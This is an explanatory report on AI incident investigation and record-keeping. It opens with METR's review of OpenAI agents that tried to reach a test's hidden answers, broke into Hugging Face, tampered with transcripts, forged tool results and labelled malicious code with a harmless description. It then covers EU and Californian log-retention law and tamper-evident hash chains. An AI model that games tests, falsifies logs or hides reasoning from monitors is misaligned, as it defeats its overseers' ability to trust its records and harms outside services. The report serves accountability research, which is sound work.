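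The agents' motive would have been hard to work out from their actions alone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. They could have submitted it and passed, but they spent days on other schemes. Their written reasoning shows that they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader.

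GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in learning about the scoring system or gaining access to it, and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scoring system as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

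They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring system. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Most of the 100 agents expressed both interests, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't deter an agent that wants to know how its work will be graded.

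Outsiders can't easily settle the question. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased the rest, sometimes without being sure what a passage meant.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The agents wrote openly about cheating, which is one reason to take their written reasoning seriously. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, yet a search found none planning to disguise their reasoning to fool the grader. METR doesn't know why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning.

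Other training could make reasoning much less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others, in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. The study also found that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the misbehaviour. An investigator who finds no mention of cheating therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before drawing any conclusion. Ezell and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its actions.

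It's safer to treat an agent's written reasoning as evidence that may be wrong, and compare it with what the agent did. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating wrote that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When the agents it had assigned to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This fits the stated motive, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

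The comparison can also show what the reasoning leaves out. Greenblatt (2026) writes in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But the harmless-sounding description on the malicious code would mislead anyone who read it, whatever the agent had written about its intentions. A search for stated plans to deceive people will miss such cases.

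### False entries in the transcripts

The actions and tool results recorded in a transcript can be false too. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had made a tool call appear to return something it hadn't. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and in some of them the agent revealed it by remarking in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The investigators can't rule out subtler cases.

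This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI may mean different logs from the ones it gave METR, but its report doesn't explain the difference.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after agents gained administrator access to the service. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages but never saw them succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was seriously altered. A tamper-evident log might have let them rule that out, but they can't do so from the copy.

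### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues sort the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools, and METR had much of what they list.

| What the 2025 paper asks for | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents | Yes |
| Reasoning and actions | For about 1,300 agents, with small gaps and some false tool results |
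| Times of actions | Exact times for 20 actions, estimates for the others |
| Logs of the surrounding code and systems | No direct access, but it could request data |
| Documentation of the model and its training | Some, partly withheld from publication |
| The same models, to run again | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| What the tools contained and returned | A copy of the board, and explanations from OpenAI staff |

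The most serious gap was the lack of access to the main model, an unreleased research system that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, a sensible precaution with a dangerous model. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether it still misbehaved when given a solvable task or when the message board was removed. They also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

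The paper's list has no separate entry for messages between agents, although they would fall under the inputs and outputs it recommends keeping. A separate entry was warranted in this case, because the messages showed how agents divided up the work and investigators could use them to test whether the transcripts were complete.

Few outside investigators get detailed logs from an AI agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage, and Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices described what could happen but didn't include the prompts or the model's reasoning, so outsiders couldn't tell whether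 the model had mistaken the email's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, such as Anthropic's 30 days, and extending it when an incident needs investigation. For agents with risky tasks, such as spending a user's money, they suggest a longer period from the start. Under a strict 30-day rule, the logs from 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, would have expired on 10 August. METR received the fuller set of transcripts on 15 August, so the investigation depended on a longer retention period or on someone suspending deletion.

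Keeping logs for a long time can mean keeping stolen data, even when the logs come from a test with no real users. The agents had posted private database records from Hugging Face on the board, so anyone who keeps the board also keeps those records. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving complete logs only to investigators who request them.

### Who controls the records

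OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. But it also invited the investigators back twice and supplied far more data than it had at first. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

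METR's agreement left out much of the incident, including the improvised message boards that agents had been using since May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR saw only one transcript from the weeks before 6 July. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh copy of the service on that date had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old service's storage when it took that service offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the new copy started empty and the old data still exists, in which case a later investigator could ask for it.

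The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents like the Hugging Face one. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, or at least review the company's work. A reviewer who gets all the evidence from the company still has to trust its account of what evidence exists.

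Hugging Face's logs help with part of that problem because OpenAI doesn't control them. METR used Hugging Face's published timeline for some technical details of the intrusion. An investigator with the underlying logs could also match the requests that reached Hugging Face against the actions in OpenAI's transcripts. A request with no matching action would point to a missing transcript or a false entry. The investigator would still need OpenAI's transcripts to find out why an agent sent a request, because Hugging Face's logs can't show that.

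## European rules on keeping logs and deleting personal data

METR's investigators could study the July break-in only because OpenAI still had its agents' transcripts a month later. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to keep logs from some AI systems for at least six months. But EU data-protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and both laws often cover the same files.

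The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A general chatbot or a scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside both annexes, in which case the Act doesn't require a log.

### What a log must contain

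The main rule, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, or to monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

The general rule mentions neither inputs nor outputs. Suppose an employer uses software to screen CVs, and the log for one applicant contains the time, the software version, her applicant number, her score of 41, the cut-off of 60, and the name of the manager who confirmed the rejection. With enough entries, the employer could notice that scores had suddenly dropped, or that the manager was confirming every rejection within two seconds. But the log doesn't include her CV, so it wouldn't show if the software had misread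 her eight years of experience as three.

A provider could reasonably argue that this log complies. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and that the choice should follow from the system's purpose and risk assessment. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both CV screeners and surgical robots. A provider whose risk assessment names misread CVs as a serious danger would find it hard to defend a log that can't reveal them, but the provider writes the assessment and could leave that danger out.

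The Act explains the rule in more ambitious terms in recital 71, which describes information on how systems "perform throughout their lifetime" as essential for tracing what they did (quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The screening log would show how many people the software rejected, but not how many it rejected by mistake.

### Remote biometric identification

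The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on street cameras with a police database. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

If the police stop the wrong man, an investigator can therefore compare the camera image with the database photo. She can also check a sample of past matches to estimate how many were wrong. But the rule doesn't cover images that produced no match, so she may not be able to estimate how often the system missed someone who was in the database.

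Police who use such a system on recorded footage to look for a particular suspect generally need authorisation, which they may request up to 48 hours afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use and delete the personal data linked to it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must still document the search in the police file. A later reviewer could learn that an unauthorised search took place but probably couldn't see whose face the police had searched for.

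Lawmakers named the input in the logging requirements for this Annex III category, which makes it harder to argue that the general rule requires logs to include it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds no prescribed minimum log contents for any other Annex III category.

### How long providers and deployers must keep records

| Article | Who must comply | What they keep | For how long |
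|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical and quality documents | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | A period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Logs under its control | The same |

An employer has to keep only logs "under its control", so it has no duty to keep a log that it can't reach on a supplier's servers. The supplier then has to keep that log under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Other law can override both duties, and the Act specifically mentions data-protection law. A regulator can demand access to the provider's logs, but only those the provider controls.

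*Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the contents of the ten-year file: the technical documentation, the quality-management documents, the decisions of outside assessors, and the provider's declaration that the system complies. These papers can show how the provider designed and tested a CV screener, but they don't include any applicant's CV or score. EU countries must decide how to keep the file available if the provider goes bankrupt, but Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

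The two duties are easy to confuse. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to checking compliance, attributes the log duty to Article 18, so a company that relied on it might think it had to keep logs for ten years.

### What applies today

As of early December 2026, nobody has to keep a log under these articles yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment among the postponed uses. The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26.

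Its stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the standards will set out how providers can comply, so they may eventually give more detail on what belongs in a log. The European Commission has also been slow with its guidance. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft of May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk and left the compliance duties for later.

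Some systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a provider puts a CV screener on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so an employer could buy the same product in 2029 and still have no duty to keep its logs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. AI suppliers often update their software, so a dispute about what counts as a "significant" change seems likely.

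The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order an operator under its supervision to retain any data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance, much like a litigation hold. This power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It isn't among the postponed rules.

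### The duty to delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers AI inputs that contain personal data. An organisation may process only the data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR doesn't set a specific retention period, so each organisation has to choose one and be able to justify it.

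People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, for instance because the organisation no longer needs it. The organisation may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. It may also refuse if it keeps the data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, and erasure would seriously impair that work. Measuring a screening tool's error rate might qualify as statistics, but an employer that used the same data to reconsider one applicant's rejection would need another justification.

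Under the exception for legal duties, an employer can usually refuse to erase a log entry for the first six months, because Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to keep the log. After that, whether it can refuse depends on what retention period suits the system's purpose, which no authority has yet defined. The employer also can't treat the AI Act as general permission to keep personal data, because the Omnibus states that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two articles on bias checks and on supervised testing schemes.

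The article on bias checks sometimes lets a provider use especially sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, to find out whether a system discriminates. It also requires the provider to delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This limits how long anyone can misuse the data, but a later auditor who doubts the correction can't repeat the test on the same data.

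### What courts and regulators have decided

No EU court or data-protection authority seems to have ruled directly on how long an organisation may keep AI inputs for an audit. The closest judgment from the EU's Court of Justice, in October 2022, concerned an ordinary customer database. After a server fault in 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database and left it there for about eighteen months, until an ethical hacker reported breaking in.

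The court held that a company may use a copy of its customer data to test its systems and correct errors if this is compatible with its original reason for collecting the data. But the company may not keep the copy for longer than the testing and correction require. By that reasoning, an employer could probably keep a set of CVs to check its screening software if it set a deletion date and kept to it.

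In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case from Austria, where a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation must be clear enough to show which of their data the company used and how. A company that has deleted those data will struggle to provide it. The court didn't set a period for keeping the data.

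The UK's data-protection regulator, which applies very similar principles, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024. It found that some tools collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build large databases of possible candidates without their knowledge.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose an EU employer, using software that the new rules cover, rejects the applicant with eight years of experience on 1 March 2028. The rules require the employer to have told her that it uses the software. Nine months later, on 1 December, she learns that the employer interviewed a man with half her experience, and she complains.

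The employer had to keep the log for at least six months, a period that ended on 1 September. Unless it should have chosen a longer period, it may have deleted the score, the cut-off and the name of the manager who confirmed the rejection. The AI Act never required the employer to keep the applicant's CV. The Act entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but it sets no separate period for keeping the material needed to give one. The only AI Act record certain to remain is the supplier's technical documentation, which an equality body could ask to see through the market regulator.

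National deadlines for discrimination claims largely determine whether the GDPR allowed the employer to keep more. German law generally gives a rejected applicant two months to claim compensation from the employer, so a German employer would find it hard to justify keeping her file until December on the basis of a possible claim. In France she has five years, so an employer there has good grounds to keep the file in case she sues. The GDPR exception allows the employer to keep the file but does not require it.

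She is better placed than the patient whose recording is gone, because she probably has her own copy of the CV. She can use it to show that she listed eight years, but not that the software read this as three. She also has no copies of the other candidates' applications, which she would need to prove that the employer treated men with similar experience better. If the software had scored a video interview instead, she might not have a copy of it.

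Deletion could also hurt the employer. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of Galina Meister, a rejected applicant in Germany who wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else. The court found that she had no right to the information, but that an employer's refusal to give any could count towards a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must disprove. Deleting records on a fixed schedule isn't the same as refusing to disclose them, but an employer that faces such a presumption and has no records will have little evidence to rebut it.

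If she had suspected something in May, she could have asked the employer to restrict the use of her data instead of erasing it. The GDPR gives people this right when an organisation no longer needs their data but they need it for a legal claim. Few rejected applicants are likely to know about this right.

### California's four-year rule

An employer in California would still have to keep most of what she needs. The state's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They require employers to keep records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The previous period was two years.

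The definition in the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers data "used in or resulting from" the system, including data from or about individual applicants, so it includes both the CV and the score. It also covers data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. The four years run from the date of the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later.

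The rule applies to employment agencies and to employers with at least five workers. It also counts anyone who screens applicants for an employer as an employer, which probably includes some software suppliers. It covers only employment, so it does not apply to a Californian hospital's AI scribe or a bank's credit model. The state's law on AI-assisted police reports has a separate rule for first drafts.

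An employer that learns of a complaint to the state must keep the relevant records until the case ends or the deadline for suing passes, whichever is later. Those records include the applications and automated-decision data of every other candidate for the same job at that site, so an investigator could compare the woman's score with those of men with similar experience.

| Record, nine months after the rejection | Employer in the EU, from December 2027 | Employer in California |
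|---|---|---|
| Her CV | May have deleted it | Must still have it |
| Her score | May have deleted it | Must still have it |
| Other candidates' applications | May have deleted them | Must still have them |
| Log of who used the software | May have deleted it after six months | Must probably keep it, if one exists |
| Documents on the software's design | The supplier must have them | No general duty |

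The Californian rule also has a gap, because it requires employers to keep the records they create or receive but doesn't require software to create a log. An employer might hold every CV and score for four years without knowing which version of the software produced the scores. The rules do give employers a reason to keep the results of bias tests, since evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a discrimination case.

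### Too short, too thin, or long enough

The argument that six months is too short is strongest where people have years to complain. In France, an employer that keeps logs for only the minimum time could delete them four and a half years before the period for claims ends. The Act's defenders can point out that six months is a minimum and that logs from a recruitment tool may well have to be kept longer. But until a regulator or court says how much longer, many employers will probably keep them for only six months.

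Other critics object to what the log may leave out. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the wording of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that a human could have overseen the decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. It also cites a security standard from the non-profit OWASP that is much more specific than the Act. For security-critical actions that an AI system initiates, the standard calls for the log to show who approved the action, when, with what settings and with what result.

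The problem is worse for AI agents. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the Act's record-keeping provisions do not mention agents. A purchasing agent's log could record an order for forty toner cartridges but omit the database result that prompted it.

The lack of detail in the log seems the more serious fault. If the log never contained the CV or what the software extracted from it, keeping the log for ten years wouldn't help explain the rejected applicant's score. But adding that information strengthens the privacy objection, because a log with CVs in it reveals far more than a list of times and scores.

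Longer storage also puts more people's data at risk. A company that receives 10,000 applications a year would hold about 5,000 CVs at any time under a six-month rule and 40,000 under a four-year rule. Most would come from applicants it rejected, who gain nothing from the storage unless they complain or someone uses the files to find a fault. A thief could learn their addresses, career gaps and perhaps illnesses. The company might also be tempted to reuse the files, as the British audits found.

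California accepts more of this risk than the EU does. It requires employers to collect data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, where the law allows, and keep it for four years, although they may keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms. If an employer kept individual records, an auditor could use them three years later to check whether a screening tool had scored one group lower than another. An EU provider that had used ethnicity data to correct a bias would have had to delete that data by then. This protects the applicants, but the auditor would need another way to test the tool.

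## Tamper-evident logs and what they prove

A Californian employer has to keep its hiring records for four years, but that rule alone gives no way to tell whether someone changed a score in the second year. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, note that the EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against such changes. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect a change, though it can't prevent one. It usually relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file does.

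### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a scribe's supplier logs the visit at which the patient says she takes 15 mg of prednisolone. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What it records | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:20, audio received | 0000 (a fixed starting value) | 7c1e |
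| 2 | 09:21, AI draft generated: "prednisolone 50 mg" | 7c1e | b40d |
| 3 | 09:30, doctor edited the draft; signed note has "50 mg" | b40d | 2f96 |

The software calculates each entry's hash from everything else in the row, including the previous hash. Suppose someone at the supplier changes entry 2 to "15 mg", so that the doctor appears to have introduced the error. The altered entry has a new hash, say 91aa, but entry 3 still contains b40d. An auditor who recalculates the hashes in order will find the mismatch.

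To hide the change, the supplier also has to write 91aa into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from 2f96 to, say, 5d03. In a longer log, the supplier would have to repeat this for every later entry. A computer can do that in seconds, and afterwards every link matches again.

### Leaving the last hash with an outsider

If someone else already has the log's last hash, they can detect that the supplier has rebuilt the log. Suppose the supplier has to send that hash to the hospital every evening. The hospital has 2f96 on file, the rebuilt log ends in 5d03, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different log that ends in 2f96. The supplier could still alter an entry unnoticed before sending that evening's hash, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

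Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much the deposit adds, using simulated logs of 10,000 entries from AI agents. They tampered with each log at ten positions. A plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. It also missed every fork, where an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent with itself. Adding a summary hash for every batch of 100 entries caught the changes to the last entry, but only an outside deposit caught the forks.

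Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested that a company could chain its accounting records and send the final hash to an outside service. The service would combine its clients' hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash was left. It could then print that hash in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. With 1,024 clients, each would need to save only ten other hashes to prove that the printed hash included its own.

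Surety, a timestamping company, prints its hashes in *The New York Times*. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* explains that anyone with an archived copy of the newspaper can then check a client's file without relying on the company.

Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers store. They estimate that 100,000 log entries would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper blockchains. The main advantage of a public blockchain is that the two sides in a dispute don't need to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A hospital and its supplier can agree on that in their contract, so a timestamping company would probably be enough for them.

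### AuditWeave

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a free software library of the same name, which keeps a hash-chained log of AI-assisted work. The log records six kinds of event: a source document or dataset, the retrieval of material from a source, a transformation of data, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each entry names the person or system responsible and links to the earlier events it depended on. These links are separate from the hash chain, which fixes only the order of the entries.

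An auditor uses the links to work backwards from a conclusion. In an example on the PyPI page for the *AuditWeave* library, a user asks an AI system why third-quarter revenue beat the forecast, and the system cites a one-time licence sale of $0.7 million. The auditor follows the links from that answer to the model's output, then to the retrieval that supplied the material, and finally to contract 4471, which records the sale. The library lists these steps in order, one line each, and reports whether the chain is intact. With a medical scribe, an auditor could use the same method to trace a signed note back to the draft, the transcript and the audio.

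The auditor has to trust the links, however, because the organisation's own code supplies them. If a programmer forgets to link a decision to one of the documents behind it, that document won't appear in the list, even though the chain is intact.

Nakrani tested the library on freshly made logs by editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event, or inserting a forged one. The library detected all 2,000 alterations, 500 of each kind. Nakrani treats this as a check that the software works as designed, since such changes are bound to break a hash chain. Nakrani doesn't specify whether any of the deletions removed the last event, which would leave a shorter chain with every link intact.

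Recording an event took about 22 microseconds in a log of 10,000 events, a delay users wouldn't notice because language models are so much slower. Checking a log of 100,000 took 1.2 seconds. But the same speed would let a forger who controlled the file rebuild all 100,000 entries in about four seconds, at the rate Nakrani measured for the largest log.

Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave can't detect a rebuilt chain on its own, and leaves depositing hashes with an outside party to future work. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a similar system for AI agents that already includes a timestamp from a trusted service. A hospital using AuditWeave could also fix most of this weakness itself by emailing the last hash to an outsider every evening.

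Cryptographic signatures for reviewers are another planned feature. Until the library has them, someone who can write to the log could presumably enter a sign-off in a doctor's name. AuditWeave seems to have few users so far. pepy.tech's *auditweave* page shows 1,054 downloads, including automated ones, in roughly the first three months.

AuditWeave builds on *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which also argues that logs should cover decisions made long before a particular output. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a patient safety office notices delayed follow-ups after doctors began using a note-drafting assistant. The office needs to know which version and settings were in use for each visit, and who approved the wider rollout. A log that started with the audio of each visit would not record the approval.

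### Which sources affected the answer

AuditWeave can list the documents a model received, but the list doesn't show which of them affected the answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) try to measure each document's effect by removing one at a time, running the model again, and comparing the two answers.

The influence score runs from 0 to 1. Four-fifths of it depends on the proportion of words that appear in only one of the two answers being compared, and the rest depends on the same proportion for citations. Suppose the answer changes from "Both men were American" to "Both were American directors". The two versions contain five different words and share three of them, so the word part is 2/5. If the citations stay the same, the score is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, even though both versions give the same nationality.

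Faizan and Alharthi report one worked example. Their system gave a model ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. But one of these counted as having weak influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The average score was 0.97, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.65. The cited document was "weak" only because the method normally compares each score with the median for that question. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the words or citations, which may reflect how easily the model rewords its answers more than where it found the facts.

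They also ran the system on 7,405 questions. It answered 53.5% correctly and had an average citation score of 71.6%. But they turned off the influence test here, because testing ten documents means running the model eleven times per question. So it is still unclear how often the cited documents differ from the influential ones.

Even a better influence test would need the full text of every document and access to the same model. An organisation that kept only the documents' hashes couldn't run it.

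### What a hash can prove after deletion

AuditWeave can store the hash of a confidential source instead of the source itself. Suppose the hospital logs the hash of the audio on 1 March, leaves the log's last hash with an outsider that evening, and deletes the audio on 31 March. In June the supplier finds a copy in an old backup. If the copy's hash matches the one in the log, the copy is identical to the audio the hospital hashed, even though nobody supervised the backup. If the patient recorded the visit on her own phone, her file will have a different hash, so the log can't be used to confirm or refute it.

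If no copy turns up, the hash can't restore the recording or show whether the patient said "fifteen" or "fifty". It can't even show that the file contained speech, because the hash of an hour of silence looks like any other.

The proof can also expire, because a matching hash no longer shows that a copy is genuine once someone discovers how to make a second file with the same hash. Bayer and colleagues proposed renewing a timestamp with a stronger method before the old one fails. They corrected an earlier proposal to renew only the certificate, because the new timestamp has to cover the document as well. A hospital that has deleted the audio therefore can't renew its proof this way.

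Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and nothing in the announcement suggests that common hash functions are affected. Still, an organisation that expects to rely on a hash for decades should plan to replace the hash function eventually.

### Hashes of short personal data

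Many personal details are as easy to guess from their hashes as a dose is. There are only a billion possible nine-digit US Social Security numbers. In 2012, Ed Felten, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed out that a laptop could hash all of them in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. FTC staff wrote that by 2024 this took seconds. A date of birth is far easier to guess, because there are only about 40,000 possibilities for a living person.

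The remedy is to add a long, secret random value to the data before hashing it. With a 128-bit value, someone trying to guess a date of birth would have to combine each date with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible secrets. The secret must be stored separately from the hash, because a thief who took both would again have only 40,000 dates to try. Felten first called the secret a "salt", but withdrew the term when a reader objected that salts are usually stored openly beside the hash.

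The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, describes this method in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The board still treats such a hash as personal data, but once the organisation deletes the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data. The guidelines apply only partly to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, though the board thinks the same measures could help there.

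This lets a hospital delete personal data without breaking its log. The hash stays in the log, so an auditor can still check the entries after it. But if the hospital deletes the secret and a copy of the audio later turns up, nobody can check the copy against the log. The hospital could keep the secret for as long as it might need to make that check, and then destroy it.

### False, missing and wrong entries

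A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has recorded it. A chain would have preserved the false tool results in METR's transcripts just as well as the true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log, nobody can trust the new entries, although earlier deposits still protect the old ones.

An event that the software never logged leaves no trace. If a doctor generates three drafts and the software records only the one she keeps, the chain has no gap, because the other two were never part of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise a complete log. An auditor who suspects missing entries needs a separate record to compare with the log, such as the agents' message board that METR had.

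People may also read too much into an intact log. Faizan and Alharthi worry that users who see a detailed trace will take it as proof that the answer is correct. In the three-entry example, the original log passes every check, yet the signed note has the wrong dose. Someone still has to listen to the audio to find out that the patient said 15.

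## Rules for what to keep, for how long and in whose hands

People can listen to the audio only if someone has kept it. Archives, government agencies and researchers have proposed rules for keeping AI records, but few of these rules set how long to keep the inputs behind individual outputs.

### Existing proposals

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications policy. In *AI System Documentation* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, it recommended that organisations keep documents about how they developed and deployed a system for as long as the system is in development or use, plus an unspecified number of years. Of those who commented, the law firm DLA Piper suggested three years after a system goes out of use, and a group of music associations suggested at least seven.

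NTIA also pointed to the rules for financial and tax records as a useful comparison. American taxpayers generally keep the papers behind a tax return for three years, because the tax authority normally has that long to question it, or six years if the taxpayer left out a large part of their income. The rule covers the receipts as well as the return, so an inspector can check one against the other. NTIA's recommendation mostly covers documents about the AI system rather than the original inputs needed to check its outputs.

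Government archives tend not to set a single retention period. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) tells agencies that the period depends on a record's content and function. Federal agencies have more freedom to delete under new guidance, which GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported in August. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lets an agency destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one it used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. A recording that staff used only to produce minutes would seem to qualify. If the AI tool got a budget figure wrong, the agency could already have lawfully destroyed the recording needed to check it.

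Under the federal guidance, a log of what employees did in an AI system likewise becomes a federal record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. But the system may delete the entries before anyone suspects a problem.

Researchers face similar choices about their data. *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, a 2024 paper by Tonkin and Tourte from Bristol and Oxford, lists reasons to keep machine-learning data, such as repeating an experiment or testing a model on a new group of users, and reasons it may have to be deleted, such as a participant withdrawing consent. Tonkin and Tourte set no retention periods, but they warn that it can be extremely difficult to work out afterwards what people consented to. A hospital that keeps recordings should therefore store the terms of the patient's consent with each one.

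The Socioscope, a research project on food systems, is much stricter about originals. Its interviewers recorded about 1,430 hours with farms, shops, town councils and others in 31 countries, and AI models transcribe and translate the recordings. Nobody may overwrite or delete an original, according to *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026). The team saves each transcript or translation separately and logs the model version that produced it. When a better speech-recognition model comes out, the team can run it on the original audio and keep both transcripts. Going back to the audio has also exposed errors, such as an interviewer's words attributed to the interviewee because their voices were similar.

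Research data is usually kept for three to five years. The project got permission to keep its data for fifteen, after a privacy review that took nine months and cost about €15,000. But its interviewees had signed consent forms and were offered a promotional video in return, which puts them in a very different position from a patient who tells her doctor about her drug use. A hospital could adopt the rule against overwriting originals but not the rule against deleting them.

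Technical standards are still in progress. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage. The German engineering association VDE's list of topics in the European draft includes how to choose which events to log, but not retention periods.

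### How long errors take to appear

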